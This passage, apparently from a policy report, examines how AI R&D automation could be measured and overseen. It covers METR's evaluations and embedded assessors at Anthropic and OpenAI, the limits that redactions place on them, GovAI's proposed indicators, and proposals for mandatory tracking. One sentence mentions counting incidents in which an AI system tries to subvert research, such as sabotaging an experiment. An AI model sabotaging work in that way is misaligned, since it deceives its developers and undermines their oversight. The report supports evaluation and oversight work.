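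METR (2026) has also proposed a new way to summarise how well an agent does on an optimisation problem, which evaluators could apply to existing tests such as RE-Bench and MLE-bench. In the same note, METR points out that a rise in models' overall abilities is the most direct sign of faster research, but it appears only after a more capable model exists. Tests of research skill can give an earlier but less certain signal.

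Held-out tasks prevent contamination but leave open who runs the test. Results on OpenAI's unpublished PaperBench papers can't reassure anyone else unless an outsider runs the test and reports the result.

METR's independence has limits too. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and it acknowledges that these companies have given it free access to models and tokens. An evaluator that depends on companies for access has a reason not to offend them. Even so, METR published a finding that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate, and Anthropic later gave it deeper access.

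### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

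Embedded assessors can learn things that benchmark scores can't show. They could read a sample of delegated tasks and check how often the classifier was right, or compare the mix of tasks in March and October. They could also see whether a team that used fewer agents made slower progress. OpenAI's agreements came two months after its intern announcement, so assessors working under them could not have checked that claim beforehand.

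Redaction is the weak point. METR's November assessment, which began before Anthropic announced the new arrangement, shows how much a company can remove while leaving the main conclusions in place. But the assessors had the right to report that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether their findings depended on it. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much of the case they can't see, which they wouldn't know from a company's own report.

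### A common set of measures

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, has proposed measures that every company could track. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper from March whose first author is Alan Chan and not the Chan of the MLE-bench paper, list 14. They regard MLE-bench and PaperBench as useful early signals but consider benchmarks insufficient. Raw scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Four of their other measures address gaps in OpenAI's evidence:

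| Measure | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trials comparing people, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the result | Expensive, and human skill varies between trials |
| Researchers' time, by activity | Which work agents have taken over | Companies would have to monitor staff |
| Share of AI-made work with defects, by level of review | How many errors get past people | Someone has to trace each error back to its source |
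| Computing costs as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | The share also rises when a company buys chips for a bigger model |

The third row matters most for safety, and none of OpenAI's three main measures resembles it. If an organisation's agents write twice as much code but nobody notices the extra mistakes, it has gained little. Chan, Padarath and colleagues also want companies to count incidents in which an AI system tries to subvert research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and to list the actions that agents may take without human approval.

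GovAI's authors recommend reading the measures together. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also rise, that is more alarming than either trend alone. OpenAI's November report includes sections on how researchers spend their time and on the cost of agents relative to human labour, so companies can collect at least some of this data. They expect companies to volunteer good benchmark results for marketing and recruiting, and warn that companies may omit weak ones.

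The authors suggest that companies report sensitive figures, such as how they divide their computing power, confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals. That would address Anthropic's worry about helping rivals. But a total for five companies could hide the most important case, in which one of them is racing ahead.

*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) on the findings of an expert workshop, makes a similar case for better indicators. It also warns that indicators may not resolve disagreement, because experts who expect research automation to cause runaway progress and experts who expect it to run into bottlenecks make different assumptions and can often fit the same data to their own views. For example, a doubling in agents' success rate could mean that full automation is near or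 that the easy half of the work is finished.

### Making the tracking mandatory

OpenAI wrote in September that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, went further in a separate post. According to Kahn, he supports making the companies' voluntary safety frameworks mandatory, with enforcement by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report.

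A duty to publish would stop companies from withholding their numbers when they became embarrassing, but the numbers would be comparable only if a regulator also set the definitions. OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% could both be accurate without showing which company is further along. Auditors could correct errors in either figure, but they would also need a written standard for what the figures are supposed to prove.

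OpenAI's next goal, a system due by March 2028, lacks such a standard. OpenAI's two descriptions of the system differ on whether people will supervise it. Kahn expects it to set its own research questions, which neither description requires. OpenAI could settle what counts as meeting the goal well before the date by publishing the required tasks or speed-up, the amount of human help allowed, and the name of an outside body that will decide.
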